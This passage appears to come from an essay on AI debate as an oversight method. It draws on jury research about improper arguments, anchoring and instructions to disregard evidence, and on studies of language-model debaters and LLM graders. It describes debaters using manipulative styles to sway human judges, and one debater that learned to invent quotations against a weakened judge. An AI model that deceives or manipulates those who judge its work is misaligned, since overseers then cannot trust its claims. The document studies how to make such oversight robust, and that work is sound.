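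Mock-jury research suggests that the banned appeals affect decisions. Platania and Moran (1999) showed mock jurors the sentencing stage of a capital trial, with or without improper arguments that a prosecutor had made in a real case. Those who heard the improper arguments recommended death significantly more often. But choosing between death and life imprisonment calls for moral judgment, so the study doesn't show that similar remarks would make jurors more likely to mistake an innocent person for a guilty one.

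A request for money can influence jurors without breaking any rule. In *The More You Ask For, the More You Get*, Chapman and Bornstein (1996) gave mock jurors the same facts about a woman who blamed her contraceptive pill for her cancer, but varied the amount she requested.

| Amount requested | Average award (approximate) |
|---|---|
| $100 | $1,000 |
| $20,000 | $36,000 |
| $5 million | $440,000 |
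| $1 billion | $490,000 |

Psychologists call this pull towards an initial number anchoring. The mock jurors responded even to figures that no lawyer could seriously have offered as an estimate, though the effect flattened at the top, where a request 200 times larger raised the average award by only about a tenth. Jurors have little idea what an illness is worth in dollars, so some reliance on a lawyer's figure might be sensible if the figure were informative. Most American courts let lawyers name a sum for pain and suffering, but a few do not.

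A debater could use an anchor whenever the judge has to estimate a quantity, such as how often a pump will fail. Asking the judge to write down an estimate before reading either side would make the anchor's effect easier to detect but would not remove it.

### Four manipulative styles in AI debate

The experiment by Liu and colleagues tests persuasive style more directly, because language models did the debating and the right answers were known. The models debated four short detective stories. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. The people judging the debates had not read the stories.

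Each debate had six turns, in an order much like that of a trial. Both sides first retold the facts without accusing anyone, then argued their cases, and finally rebutted each other without adding new evidence. The debaters had to stick to facts from the story. For each story, the researchers wrote one plain debate and 16 in which one side argued in a manipulative style, making 68 debates in all. Each of the four styles appeared in two versions for each side. Only the manipulative side's arguments and rebuttals differed from the plain debate.

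The researchers recruited 400 people online and analysed the verdicts of 369. Each person judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for picking the real culprit. Overall, the manipulative styles shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). This figure is half the difference between a side's chance of winning when it used a manipulative style and its chance when its opponent did. In an evenly balanced debate, using such a style would raise a side's chance of winning from 50% to about 59%.

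| Style | What the manipulated side did | Shift in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Chose one incriminating point early and measured all later evidence against it | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two explanations | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) |
| Jargon | Restated ordinary facts in legal or technical language | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) |
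| Verbosity | Added a second relevant reason with its supporting facts | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) |

No single style had a statistically significant effect. Only about 74 people saw each one, so the study could easily have missed an effect of this size. It also found no evidence that any style worked better than the others.

Before the human study, six language models judged every debate. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. They regenerated the rest. Because of this selection, the result doesn't measure the average effect of using jargon or a fallacy. It may be closer to what training would produce, since training also keeps whatever moves the judge.

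The opponent in these debates could not respond to the manipulation, because the researchers left its turns exactly as they were in the plain version. Nobody pointed out a false choice or explained the jargon. A real opponent could have done both, and exposing bad arguments is the main purpose of debate. The study shows that these styles can sway people when nobody challenges them, but it doesn't show how much of the effect would remain after a competent reply.

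The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may protect people from it. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may be more likely to call a side biased after voting against it.

Speaking order seemed to matter about as much as the styles did. People chose correctly 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Measured in the same way as the styles, that is a shift of 11 percentage points towards the side that spoke first. However, each story was only tested in one order, with the culprit's accuser speaking first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could reflect which stories were easier. As a rough check, the six language models judged the plain debates and were right in 5 of 12 verdicts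 when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 8 of 12 when it spoke second. That makes it less likely that the stories where the accuser spoke first were easier, but four stories are too few to be sure.

### Whether courtroom rules would stop them

Most of what the manipulated debaters did would be acceptable in a closing argument.

Anchoring, as Liu and colleagues used it, is ordinary emphasis. In their courtroom example, a prosecutor keeps returning to an inconsistency in the defendant's alibi and asks whether the defence's evidence outweighs it. Trial lawyers would call that a theme. A trial judge might object to it in an opening, but the manipulated debaters began only in the third turn, when argument was allowed.

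Courtroom rules bar only some of the fallacies because courts have no general rule against bad logic. One of the study's examples of a hasty generalisation treats a defendant's single outburst at a colleague as proof of what he was capable of on the night of the crime. The ban on character evidence would probably exclude that argument. A debater who misquotes the opponent to refute a weaker claim is misstating the record. One of the study's false choices is that either the defendant was at the scene or the witness invented the whole encounter. Many courts forbid prosecutors to argue that jurors can acquit only if they find that a witness lied, because jurors can also acquit if they are unsure whom to believe.

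Courts would mostly allow the other fallacies and leave the opponent to answer them. A lawyer may argue that a witness changed her story because she had just met the defence's lawyer, even if the timing is the only evidence. He may attack a forensic method because insurers funded the laboratory that invented it, or restate his conclusion as if it were a reason.

Jargon would also be allowed, as long as the lawyer does not misstate the law or add facts that an expert should have supplied. Courts have had little need for a rule against it, since a lawyer who bores or confuses the jury usually hurts their own case. This restraint may be weaker in AI debate, because a judge who expects to understand only part of an expert argument may take technical language as a sign of competence. A screener could rewrite each passage in plain words and ask the debater to confirm that the meaning is unchanged,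 which goes further than any court does.

A time or word limit would restrict verbosity, but the verbosity in this study was probably not manipulative. The longer speeches contained a second relevant reason and new supporting facts, which a careful judge should give some weight. However, the plain side also had a second reason available and was not allowed to use it. Equal limits would address that imbalance, but they would not stop a debater from filling its share with repetition.

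Courtroom rules therefore offer little protection against these styles, because they control what a lawyer may rely on far more closely than how persuasively he may present it. Comments from Liu and colleagues' participants suggest asking judges to list the physical evidence before voting. Participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Those who focused on it may simply have been better judges, or have read stories in which the physical evidence was clearer, but designers could easily test whether listing it improves verdicts.

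### Whether the judge needs the later speeches

Another way to limit manipulative argument is to allow less argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared full debates with versions that stopped after the opening statements. Unlike openings in court, these could contain argument. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic gave its view of the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the full debates, both sides also wrote rebuttals.

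The study used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles, with five pairings of a stronger model and a weaker judge. It scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. In three pairings, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with full debate than when the solver defended its answer without a critic. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, debate made no measurable difference.

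Rebuttals added almost nothing, and one good criticism seems to have been enough. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time, and their scores did not differ significantly.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the researchers reviewed a sample of the judge's correct verdicts. The judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of them without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead, and more speeches would not help a judge that does this.

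These results may not hold for debaters trained to win. The critic in this study was free to agree with the solution, so it never had to defend a falsehood, and nobody trained it against the judge. In the Google DeepMind study, Bob learned to invent quotations when he faced a weakened judge, and letting Alice reply improved the verdicts. The value of a later speech seems to depend on whether the earlier one needed correcting. Programming problems and puzzles also let a judge check a criticism directly. The people judging the detective debates could not look up the story, so a reply might have been their only way to learn that an argument was misleading.

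## Instructions to the jury and how well jurors follow them

In *Darden*, the majority gave some weight to the trial judge's reminder that lawyers' arguments are not evidence. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested how well jurors follow instructions, and they still disagree.

### Four kinds of instruction

| Instruction | What jurors should do | Example from the pump case |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to disregard | Give an item no weight | "Disregard the nurse's remark that the hospital has settled two similar claims" |
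| Limiting instruction | Use an item for one purpose but not another | "The technician's email may show that the hospital knew of a possible fault, but not that the pump was faulty" |
| Caution about weight | Check for particular weaknesses before deciding how much to believe | "Consider how long the nurse looked at the display and how well she could see it" |
| Instruction on the burden of proof | Require one side to prove its case to a stated standard | "The family must show that a fault in the pump more probably than not caused the injury" |

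Jury instructions differ in how they affect the likelihood ratio a juror assigns to an item of evidence. A juror who obeys an instruction to disregard an item treats its ratio as 1. Under a limiting instruction, the juror does this for one question but not for another. A caution about weight should bring the ratio the juror perceives closer to the true one. An instruction on the burden of proof sets the probability at which the juror should find for a party and doesn't affect any item's ratio.

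### The presumption that jurors obey

American courts presume that jurors follow their instructions. If a trial judge told the jury to ignore an improper remark, an appeal court will usually treat the error as cured. Many judges have doubted that the presumption is realistic. Justice Jackson wrote in 1949 that all practising lawyers know it to be "unmitigated fiction". Learned Hand, an influential appeal judge, thought a limiting instruction required a "mental gymnastic" that nobody could perform. In *Richardson v. Marsh* (1987), the Supreme Court defended the presumption more as a practical compromise between the interests of the state and the defendant than as a description of how jurors behave.

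The presumption that jurors follow instructions can lead to awkward results. Tanford (1990), in *The Law and Psychology of Jury Instructions*, discusses two cases in which the defendant chose not to testify. In *Lakeside v. Oregon*, the trial judge told the jury to draw no conclusion from the defendant's silence, over his lawyer's objection that this would only draw attention to it. In *Carter v. Kentucky*, the defendant asked for the instruction and the trial judge refused. The Supreme Court held that the first judge was allowed to give the instruction and that the second was required to. Tanford argues that both decisions were wrong, because experiments show that admonitions fail or backfire. But those experiments tested other kinds of evidence, such as insurance and earlier crimes. They may not apply here, because jurors can see for themselves that a defendant has not testified.

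*Bruton v. United States* (1968) is the best-known exception to the presumption that jurors follow instructions. Prosecutors tried George Bruton and William Evans together for armed postal robbery. A postal inspector testified that Evans had confessed and had named Bruton as his partner. The confession was admissible against Evans but hearsay against Bruton, who could not cross-examine Evans because Evans did not testify. The trial judge told the jurors to use the confession only against Evans. The Supreme Court reversed Bruton's conviction, holding that the risk that jurors would not or could not obey was too great when a co-defendant's confession directly accused the defendant.

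Justice White dissented, pointing out that people often hear an alleged fact and then disregard it because they have good reason to doubt it. This is plausible for a co-defendant's accusation, since someone who confesses has an obvious motive to share the blame. But this tendency does not help a defendant whose jurors believe the confession.

The Court has since decided how far the exception extends. In *Richardson*, it trusted a limiting instruction because the edited confession left out the other defendant. In *Gray v. Maryland* (1998), it refused to trust such an instruction because the prosecution had replaced the defendant's name with a blank or the word "deleted". In *Samia v. United States* (2023), it allowed a confession that mentioned "the other person", even though jurors could use the rest of the evidence to work out who that was. The Court also refuses to trust jurors to ignore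 a defendant's own confession if a judge finds it involuntary. These decisions imply that some items are harder to set aside than others, but the Court did not test which ones.

### Forgetting an item and not using it

Judges have often compared an improper remark to a bell that nobody can unring. Jerome Frank, an appeal judge, made the same point with the story of a boy told to stand in a corner and not think of a white elephant. Frank credited the story to Mark Twain, but Sklansky traced it to a Tolstoy anecdote about a white bear.

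These comparisons are about memory, but an instruction to disregard only requires jurors to leave an item out of their reasoning. People do that more often than they forget something on purpose. A teacher can mark an essay without counting the student's reputation, and a trial judge who excludes a confession has to read it first. Sklansky argues that all legal rules assume people can base a decision on some facts and set others aside, so if nobody could do this, the problem would go far beyond juries.

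His argument shows that disregarding evidence is possible, but not that people do it well. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) gave professional judges written cases, some of which contained information that the law forbade them to use. The judges had difficulty disregarding a party's demand in settlement talks, a confidential conversation with a lawyer, a rape complainant's sexual history, and a claimant's old criminal conviction. The information influenced them even when they had ruled it inadmissible themselves. However, they did disregard a confession that police had obtained by violating the right to a lawyer. They also ignored what a search had found when deciding whether the police had had sufficient grounds for it.

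Legal training therefore does not always enable judges to disregard forbidden facts, though the judges sometimes succeeded. The difference may arise because judges deal with confessions and searches under detailed rules that direct their attention to what the police did. Deciding whether a claimant deserves damages is more open-ended, so a forbidden fact can more easily affect the answer.

### Why jurors might fail

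Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why jurors use evidence that a judge has told them to disregard, and these explanations suggest different remedies.

The psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory of ironic processes holds that suppressing a thought involves two mental processes. One looks for something else to think about, and the other checks whether the unwanted thought has returned. The search takes more effort than the checking, so when someone is tired or busy, the search weakens while the checking continues and keeps bringing the thought back. The theory predicts that instructions to disregard evidence will fail most often when jurors already have a lot to keep track of.

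Reactance is the desire to recover a freedom that someone has threatened. A juror who hears "you must not consider this" may pay the item more attention because the judge has forbidden it, so the theory predicts that stern instructions will work less well than mild ones. In an experiment published in 1977, mock jurors ignored testimony that the judge ruled inadmissible, but only if he did not go on to admonish them. The result is weaker than it looks, because jurors may have been rejecting the reason for the ruling rather than the stern command. A police officer described what he saw on a stakeout, and the defence objected that the stakeout "did not legally extend" to what he observed about the defendant, which made little sense as a ground for excluding the testimony.

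Jurors may also deliberately use the evidence despite the instruction because they want the right verdict. If a recording proves that a man is guilty, some jurors will care more about his guilt than about how the police obtained the recording. These jurors understand the instruction and can follow it, so they need a reason they accept rather than clearer wording.

The story model, which the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed in the 1980s and early 1990s, suggests that jurors find it hard to disregard evidence even when they want to. According to the model, jurors build a story from the evidence and their general knowledge of how people behave, rather than adding up items of evidence one at a time. They learn the available verdicts from the judge and choose the one that best matches their story. Jurors prefer a story that is coherent and accounts for the evidence.

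Suppose a shopkeeper is on trial for burning down his own shop. The evidence shows that he bought petrol the day before the fire. A witness then says that he had recently doubled his insurance, and the judge strikes the remark and tells the jurors to disregard it. By then they may have formed a story in which he planned the fire for money and bought the petrol to start it, though the petrol could have been for his van. To obey the instruction fully, they have to disregard the insurance and also go back to treating the petrol as ambiguous.

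Sklansky accepts that jurors build stories from the evidence, but not that instructions are therefore hopeless. Sklansky argues that jurors revise their stories as new witnesses testify, and that dropping a piece of evidence is one kind of revision. Jurors also have to decide what a story must explain, and they already leave out irrelevant things they see in court, such as the furniture. Both points are reasonable, but jurors may find it easier to revise a story because of new evidence than because of a ruling, since a new witness gives them something to add while an instruction to disregard only removes something.

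### When telling jurors to disregard makes things worse

The earliest experiment, which remains the most discouraging, was run by the University of Chicago Jury Project, which played mock juries a case about a car accident. Dale Broeder reported the results in 1959. American courts generally keep a defendant's liability insurance from the jury, partly because jurors may award more if they expect an insurance company to pay.

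| What jurors heard about insurance | Average award |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $33,000 |
| The defendant was insured | $37,000 |
| The defendant was insured, followed by an instruction to disregard it | $46,000 |

Mentioning insurance raised the average award by $4,000, and instructing jurors to disregard it raised the average by another $9,000. Broeder concluded that the defendant would have been better off without the objection and instruction. Jurors may infer from an objection and a ruling that the item matters, which gives a lawyer a reason to stay silent when a witness says something improper.

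Excluding evidence of insurance does not stop jurors from discussing it. When researchers recorded the deliberations of real civil juries in Arizona, jurors often speculated about insurance in cases where nobody had mentioned it at trial.

Other early experiments also found that instructions backfired. In a 1973 experiment, hearing an illegal recording increased the conviction rate by 26% without an instruction and by 35% with one. Another researcher tried to replicate that result but could not. Broeder's result is not typical of the experiments that followed.

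### What the experiments show together

Steblay and colleagues (2006) pooled 48 studies with 8,474 participants in a meta-analysis. They expected that telling jurors to disregard evidence would either not work or backfire. They found that inadmissible evidence still had a small but robust effect on verdicts after such an instruction, whether the evidence favoured the prosecution or the defence. When a judge overruled an objection and admitted the disputed evidence, jurors seemed to give it extra attention.

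The remaining effect was larger when the judge gave no reason for excluding evidence against the defendant, or said the police had obtained it illegally. It was smaller when the judge said the evidence was unreliable, irrelevant or hearsay. Jurors also followed instructions better when the judge reminded them at the end of the trial to disregard anything ruled inadmissible.

Kassin and Sommers (1997) tested whether jurors' response to an instruction to disregard evidence depends on the judge's reason for it. Mock jurors read about a murder trial in which the prosecution offered a secretly recorded telephone conversation. The judge told some of them to disregard the recording because it was unreliable, and others because the police had made it illegally. The jurors who were told it was unreliable followed the instruction, but those who were told it was illegal convicted more often.

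Jurors who disregard an unreliable recording but not an illegally obtained one may be trying to reach an accurate verdict, rather than failing to control themselves. An unreliable recording has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so a juror who wants an accurate verdict should give it little weight anyway. But an illegally obtained recording can be accurate, and a juror who ignores it is more likely to acquit a guilty person. Courts exclude such recordings to discourage illegal searches and protect privacy. Most of the proposed restrictions on AI debaters exist only to improve accuracy, so a debate judge could usually be told that disregarding the material would make the verdict more accurate, which is the kind of reason jurors find more persuasive.

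Explaining why jurors should disregard evidence does not always help them do so. In a 1995 experiment by Kerri Pickel, mock jurors followed an instruction to disregard hearsay whether or not the judge gave a reason, but they followed an instruction to disregard a prior conviction only when the judge gave none. The explanation may have reminded them why the conviction seemed relevant.

Sklansky reviewed 33 published experiments individually and found them far less consistent than legal scholars usually claim. By a rough count of his summaries, an instruction worked at least partly or under some conditions in about half of the experiments. In most of the others it had no effect or left some influence behind, and in about five it backfired. Researchers hardly ever reproduced one another's specific results. Sklansky also found that later authors had misreported some of the favourable results.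 In an experiment at the London School of Economics in the early 1970s, evidence of a prior conviction for a similar offence increased guilty verdicts, and an instruction to disregard it eliminated the effect in both a rape case and a theft case. Later articles described this as a success in one case only, a slight effect, or no effect.

He concludes that instructions probably work, but imperfectly, and better in some circumstances than in others. He also argues that the published research makes them look less effective than they are. Some experimenters gave instructions that jurors could have followed exactly and still reached the same verdict. One told mock jurors to use a defendant's earlier trial "only to the extent it helps in determining the identity" of a bank robber, which allows the forbidden inference that a man who has offended before is probably the robber. Others asked jurors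 whether they believed the defendant was guilty, not how they would vote. Psychologists may also have been more eager to publish studies in which instructions failed, because a failure shows that the courts are wrong.

Steblay and colleagues calculated that it would take a large number of unpublished null results to cancel their main findings, but this does not show how much publication bias distorted the size of the effects. Other biases could make jurors seem more obedient than they are. Hastie and his co-authors saw mock juries obey instructions during recorded deliberations, but warned that juries may behave unusually well when researchers are watching.

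### Measuring how much an instruction achieves

Sklansky's most important criticism concerns missing comparison groups. An experiment needs three groups to show how well an instruction works. Let N be the conviction rate among jurors who never hear the item, H the rate among those who hear it without an instruction, and I the rate among those who hear it and receive the instruction. The share of the item's effect that the instruction removes is

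(H − I) / (H − N).

The share is 1 if the instruction works perfectly (I = N) and 0 if it does nothing (I = H). Some researchers measured only N and I, so they could show that an instruction did not work perfectly, but not whether it had removed most of the effect or none of it.

Engel, Golder and Rahal collected all three rates in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?* (2024). They recruited 1,432 Americans online in five waves and had them listen to about five minutes of evidence against a man accused of stealing $5,200 from his employer's safe. The case was deliberately balanced. Some participants also learned that an illegal wiretap had recorded the defendant admitting the theft. The researchers tested four ways of getting people to disregard the wiretap. The percentages below are calculated from the odds in their paper.

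| What participants heard | Guilty verdicts | Share of the wiretap's effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| No wiretap | 56% | – |
| Wiretap, no instruction | 94% | 0 |
| Wiretap and a plain instruction to disregard it | 82% | About 30% |
| Wiretap and an explanation of why using it would violate the defendant's rights | 83% | About 30% |
| Wiretap and an admission that disregarding it is hard, with a request to make an effort | 75% | About 50% |
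| Wiretap and a 50-cent bonus for matching the majority of people who had not heard it | 75% | About 50% |

All four approaches lowered convictions significantly, but none brought them down to the level without the wiretap. With about 88 people in each instructed group, the differences between the four could easily be due to chance. The comparisons are also less secure than in a single randomised experiment, because Engel and colleagues collected data from the group without the wiretap in the first wave, the uninstructed group in the fourth and the instructed groups in the fifth, and they recruited the later groups partly by political leaning.

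A confession is also an extreme test because it is such strong evidence. A person who kept using it may have reached a more accurate verdict. The result is more informative about whether people will give up good evidence for the sake of a legal principle than about whether they can discount bad evidence.

Engel and colleagues originally planned to study prior convictions. They tried five versions, varying who mentioned the defendant's record or the suspicions about him, and how closely the earlier crime resembled the theft. None detectably increased guilty verdicts, so there was no effect for an instruction to remove. This undermines the assumption that any mention of a record will harm a defendant. It does not show that criminal records never prejudice jurors, since the London experiment found an effect for similar offences.

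### A four-part package

Sandberg, Neal and O’Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, ran into the same difficulty while testing a more ambitious remedy. Their participants read about a man who shot someone in a bar fight and claimed self-defence. The forbidden evidence was an old conviction. They added up to four components to the judge's usual instruction:

- At the start, jurors promised to disregard any inadmissible evidence.
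- Jurors also gave advice to future jurors on how to disregard it.
- The judge explained that the conviction was too old to be very relevant.
- In closing, the defence lawyer suggested that the prosecution had raised it because its case was weak.

Earlier work gave some support to the last component. In two studies published in 1997, mock jurors who had reason to suspect the motives behind inadmissible information returned verdicts similar to those of jurors who never encountered it.

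The first experiment by Sandberg and colleagues divided 322 people among all 16 combinations of the components, or about 20 people each. No component had a significant effect on its own. Of the 15 effects and interactions they tested, only the interaction of all four components was significant (p = .03). Even if no component had any effect, the chance that at least one of 15 independent tests would give p < .05 would be about 54%.

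The significant four-way interaction also cannot show that people who received all four components did better than people who received none. The effect coding normally used for such designs scores each component +1 when present and −1 when absent, and the interaction is the product of the four scores. That product is +1 for both groups, so the interaction does not compare them with each other.

The second experiment compared four groups directly.

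| Group | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|
| Never read about the conviction | 43.5% |
| Read about it, with no objection | 44.7% |
| Read about it, with the standard instruction | 46.5% |
| Read about it, with the standard instruction and the full package | 37.2% |

An overall test found no significant difference among the 624 participants (p = .371). The package did significantly better than the standard instruction only on a one-tailed test (p = .049), which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. The researchers had predicted the direction, but the ordinary two-tailed test gives p = .098. They also describe people who received the standard instruction as 1.47 times more likely to convict, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the conviction rate was 1.25 times as high.

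The old conviction had no detectable effect on verdicts (p = .823). It raised guilty verdicts by 1.2 percentage points, while the package lowered them by 7.5, so the formula above would give a 625% reduction in the effect. If the reduction is real, the package probably made people more lenient in general. The defence lawyer's suggestion that the prosecution had a weak case could lower guilty verdicts whatever jurors thought of the old conviction. A fairer test would use evidence with a known effect and measure success by how closely the rate of guilty verdicts returns to that of people who never saw the evidence, rather than by how low it falls.

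Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that they included no attention checks and that their participants did not deliberate. They say the results show early promise and ask for replication, but they also present the package as having passed both experiments, which the statistics do not support.

### Whether jurors understand what they hear

A juror cannot follow an instruction without understanding it. Tanford describes a survey of Florida jurors who had just heard standard criminal instructions. Half did not understand the presumption of innocence, and 23% thought that they should convict if the evidence was evenly balanced, which puts the burden of proof on the defendant.

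Committees write many jury instructions, and they aim for legal precision. A common definition of "proximate cause" refers to a cause that produces damage "in a natural and continuous sequence", and jurors do poorly when researchers ask them to explain it. Psychologists who study language recommend shorter lists, familiar words, active verbs and fewer negatives. They also recommend that judges use people's names instead of "plaintiff" and "defendant".

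Rewriting instructions in clearer language usually helps. In one experiment, people had to apply the old rule of contributory negligence, under which an injured person who was even partly at fault could recover nothing. With the standard instruction, 38% got the result wrong, compared with 13% with a rewritten one. The rule conflicts with most people's sense of fairness, so they depended on the instruction to learn it. Rewriting made no difference when they had to decide whether speeding was negligent, because they already had a view on that. In another project, the error rate on reasonable doubt was about 32% without an instruction, 26% with the standard one and 20% with a revised version.

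Comprehension tests may exaggerate how poorly jurors understand their instructions because they usually question people individually. In *The “Kettleful of Law” in Real Jury Deliberations*, Diamond, Murphy and Rose (2012) analysed video recordings of 50 real civil juries in Arizona. The jurors discussed their instructions often and came to understand most of the law reasonably well. Legal jargon was not the main cause of their errors, so plain English alone would not have prevented most of them.

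These were typical civil cases, and few involved limiting instructions on anything important. Diamond and colleagues cite less encouraging research on death penalty cases, where mock jurors scored below 50% on the law even after deliberating. Jurors may be able to work out together what a rule about a road accident means, but not a rule that asks them to weigh reasons for execution.

In an AI debate with human judges, the instructions on the burden of proof are the easiest to improve. The designer can write them without legal language and test whether judges understand them before the debate begins. Asking judges to explain what they should do when the two cases are equally strong will reveal a mistake like the one the Florida jurors made.

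### Timing and deliberation

Judges usually give most of their instructions at the end of the trial, when jurors may already have formed a view. In one experiment, explaining the burden of proof before the evidence had a marginal effect on verdicts, while explaining it afterwards had none. But other researchers found no difference between early and late instructions, and one team found slightly better comprehension when the instructions came last. The most consistent finding Tanford reports is that repeating instructions helps. Jurors who hear an instruction both before and after the evidence know what to look for and can remember the rule when they vote.

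When Steblay and colleagues wrote, it was still largely an open question whether jurors should promise in advance to disregard inadmissible evidence. The promise in the four-part package had no significant effect on its own (p = .35).

Deliberation seems to help jurors follow instructions about evidence. In a 1994 experiment, an instruction to disregard a police officer's testimony appeared wholly effective for mock jurors who deliberated and only partly effective for those who did not. Other researchers have heard mock jurors remind each other to leave inadmissible evidence out of the discussion. A juror who wants to rely on such evidence has to say so in front of others who heard the same instruction. The pooled evidence is limited because only four of the tests that Steblay and colleagues analysed measured the effect of instructions after deliberation.

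In the 1994 experiment, jurors who deliberated also changed their verdicts to "not guilty" while still believing that the defendant was guilty. A court needs only the verdict, but designers of AI debates often ask the judge for a probability and may score the debaters on it, as Michael and colleagues did. A human debate judge who reports an honest belief may therefore reward an improper remark even while trying to follow the rules. Most debate judges also work alone, so nobody can remind them of the rules.

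### General scepticism and sensitivity to quality

A caution about how much weight to give evidence should do more than make jurors doubtful. Eyewitness evidence is the usual example, because honest witnesses can identify the wrong person and jurors find it hard to tell when they have. American courts have for decades cautioned jurors to consider factors such as the lighting, the distance and how long the witness had to look. In one early experiment, there were 12 guilty votes out of 60 without such a caution and 7 out of 60 with it, a difference that could have been due to chance.

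A caution could change jurors' decisions in two ways. These invented conviction rates show the difference.

| | Strong identification | Weak identification | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caution | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Caution that makes jurors more sceptical | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Caution that makes jurors more sensitive to quality | 70% | 20% | 50 points |

General scepticism lowers jurors' belief in every witness. It protects innocent defendants from mistaken identifications, but it also makes some prosecutions fail when the witness was right. Sensitivity means that jurors respond more strongly to the difference between good and bad evidence. An experiment can distinguish scepticism from sensitivity only if it varies the quality of the evidence as well as the instruction.

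New Jersey's supreme court called for a much fuller warning in *State v. Henderson* (2011). The resulting instruction explains how memory works and lists conditions that make an identification less reliable, including stress, a visible weapon and a line-up run by an officer who knows who the suspect is. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson tested it in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* (2015). They showed 335 mock jurors a 35-minute video of a murder trial with either a strong or a weak identification, followed by either the new instruction or a standard one. The odds of a conviction were about two and a half times as high with the standard instruction. But the new instruction reduced belief in the strong identification as much as in the weak one.

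General scepticism can change a criminal verdict because only the prosecution has to reach a high standard of proof. It has less effect when a judge has to choose between two answers. Suppose a debate judge starts at even odds, Alice's evidence favours her answer by 9 to 1, and Bob's favours his by 4 to 1. The combined odds are 9 to 4 for Alice's answer, a probability of 0.69. A warning that both debaters may be misleading might lead the judge to treat the ratios as 3 to 1 and 2 to 1. The odds then become 3 to 2 and the probability falls to 0.60, but Alice still wins. Whatever the figures, the winner stays the same if the judge starts at even odds and takes the same root of every ratio.

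A general warning would therefore make the judge less confident but no better at choosing. To correct wrong decisions without upsetting right ones, a caution has to help the judge tell good evidence from bad. For example, the judge could check whether the sentence after a quotation changes its meaning, a test that some quotations would pass and others would fail. A designer should test the caution both on debates where the honest side has the stronger evidence and on debates where it has been outargued.

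### Giving jurors something to assume

Another proposal is to give jurors a provisional assumption in place of an admonition. The trial judge would say "for the purposes of this trial, assume that the shopkeeper's insurance had not changed" instead of "disregard the remark about his insurance". Jurors would not have to believe the assumption, only reason from it, as people do with a hypothetical question.

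The explanations for jurors' failures suggest why giving them an assumption might work better. An assumption gives jurors something to think about instead of a thought to suppress. Because it forbids nothing, it may provoke less reactance. It also replaces the part of the story that the ruling removed. Jurors who assume that the shopkeeper's insurance had not changed have a reason to reconsider why he bought the petrol.

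The instruction must not help one side more than excluding the evidence would have. Jurors who hear nothing about the shopkeeper's insurance might still suspect he had increased it. Telling them to assume he had not removes that suspicion, which could be unfair to the prosecution. A more neutral version would be "assume that you have no information about any change in his insurance", but this again leaves a gap in the story.

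Of these experiments, the one by Engel and colleagues comes closest to a test. They offered people a bonus for working out what they would have decided if the wiretap had never come up. The bonus reduced the wiretap's effect more than the plain instruction did, though the difference may be due to chance. Because the bonus combined money with the hypothetical question, either could have been responsible.

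A debate designer could separate the two. In the infusion pump debate, one group of judges would be told to disregard Alice's description of a child's death. Another would be asked, "What probability would you give if Alice had only listed the log entries?" Neither group would receive a bonus. A third group would read the debate without the description, and a fourth would read it with the description but no instruction. The rates from these last two groups would be used to calculate how much of the description's effect each approach removed.

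## Whether language models follow the same instructions

Irving and colleagues expected a model to judge most debates. Some explanations for jurors' failure to follow instructions, such as reactance, have no obvious counterpart in a language model. But a model has a different difficulty because it computes its verdict from everything in its prompt, and an instruction to disregard a sentence leaves that sentence in the prompt.

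### Earlier scores that should not count

Companies often use one language model to grade another's output, and the grader's prompt may still contain a score from an earlier round. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could grade independently of such a score.

In each run, a model scored an answer from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The 20 tasks covered summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions, and each had one fixed answer of moderate to good quality. Some prompts contained a note that called the answer a revision and gave its attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers picked that score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the answer. Other prompts mentioned a revision but no score. The researchers attempted 192,000 evaluations and obtained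 185,271 usable scores.

| Model | Change in average score with the note | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The average score fell for every model, although the drop for Llama 3.1 8B could be due to chance. Several of these models were old by 2026, but the newer or more capable ones were not reliably more resistant. The models also had no information showing that the earlier scores were random, and a careful human grader might look harder at work that had already failed once.

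The researchers tested what happens when the prompt tells GPT-4.1 to ignore the note, using a single summarising task. One version told the model to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and any mention of revision. Another told it to analyse each grading criterion separately before scoring.

| Added instruction | Score without the note | Score with the note | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
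| Analyse each criterion first | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
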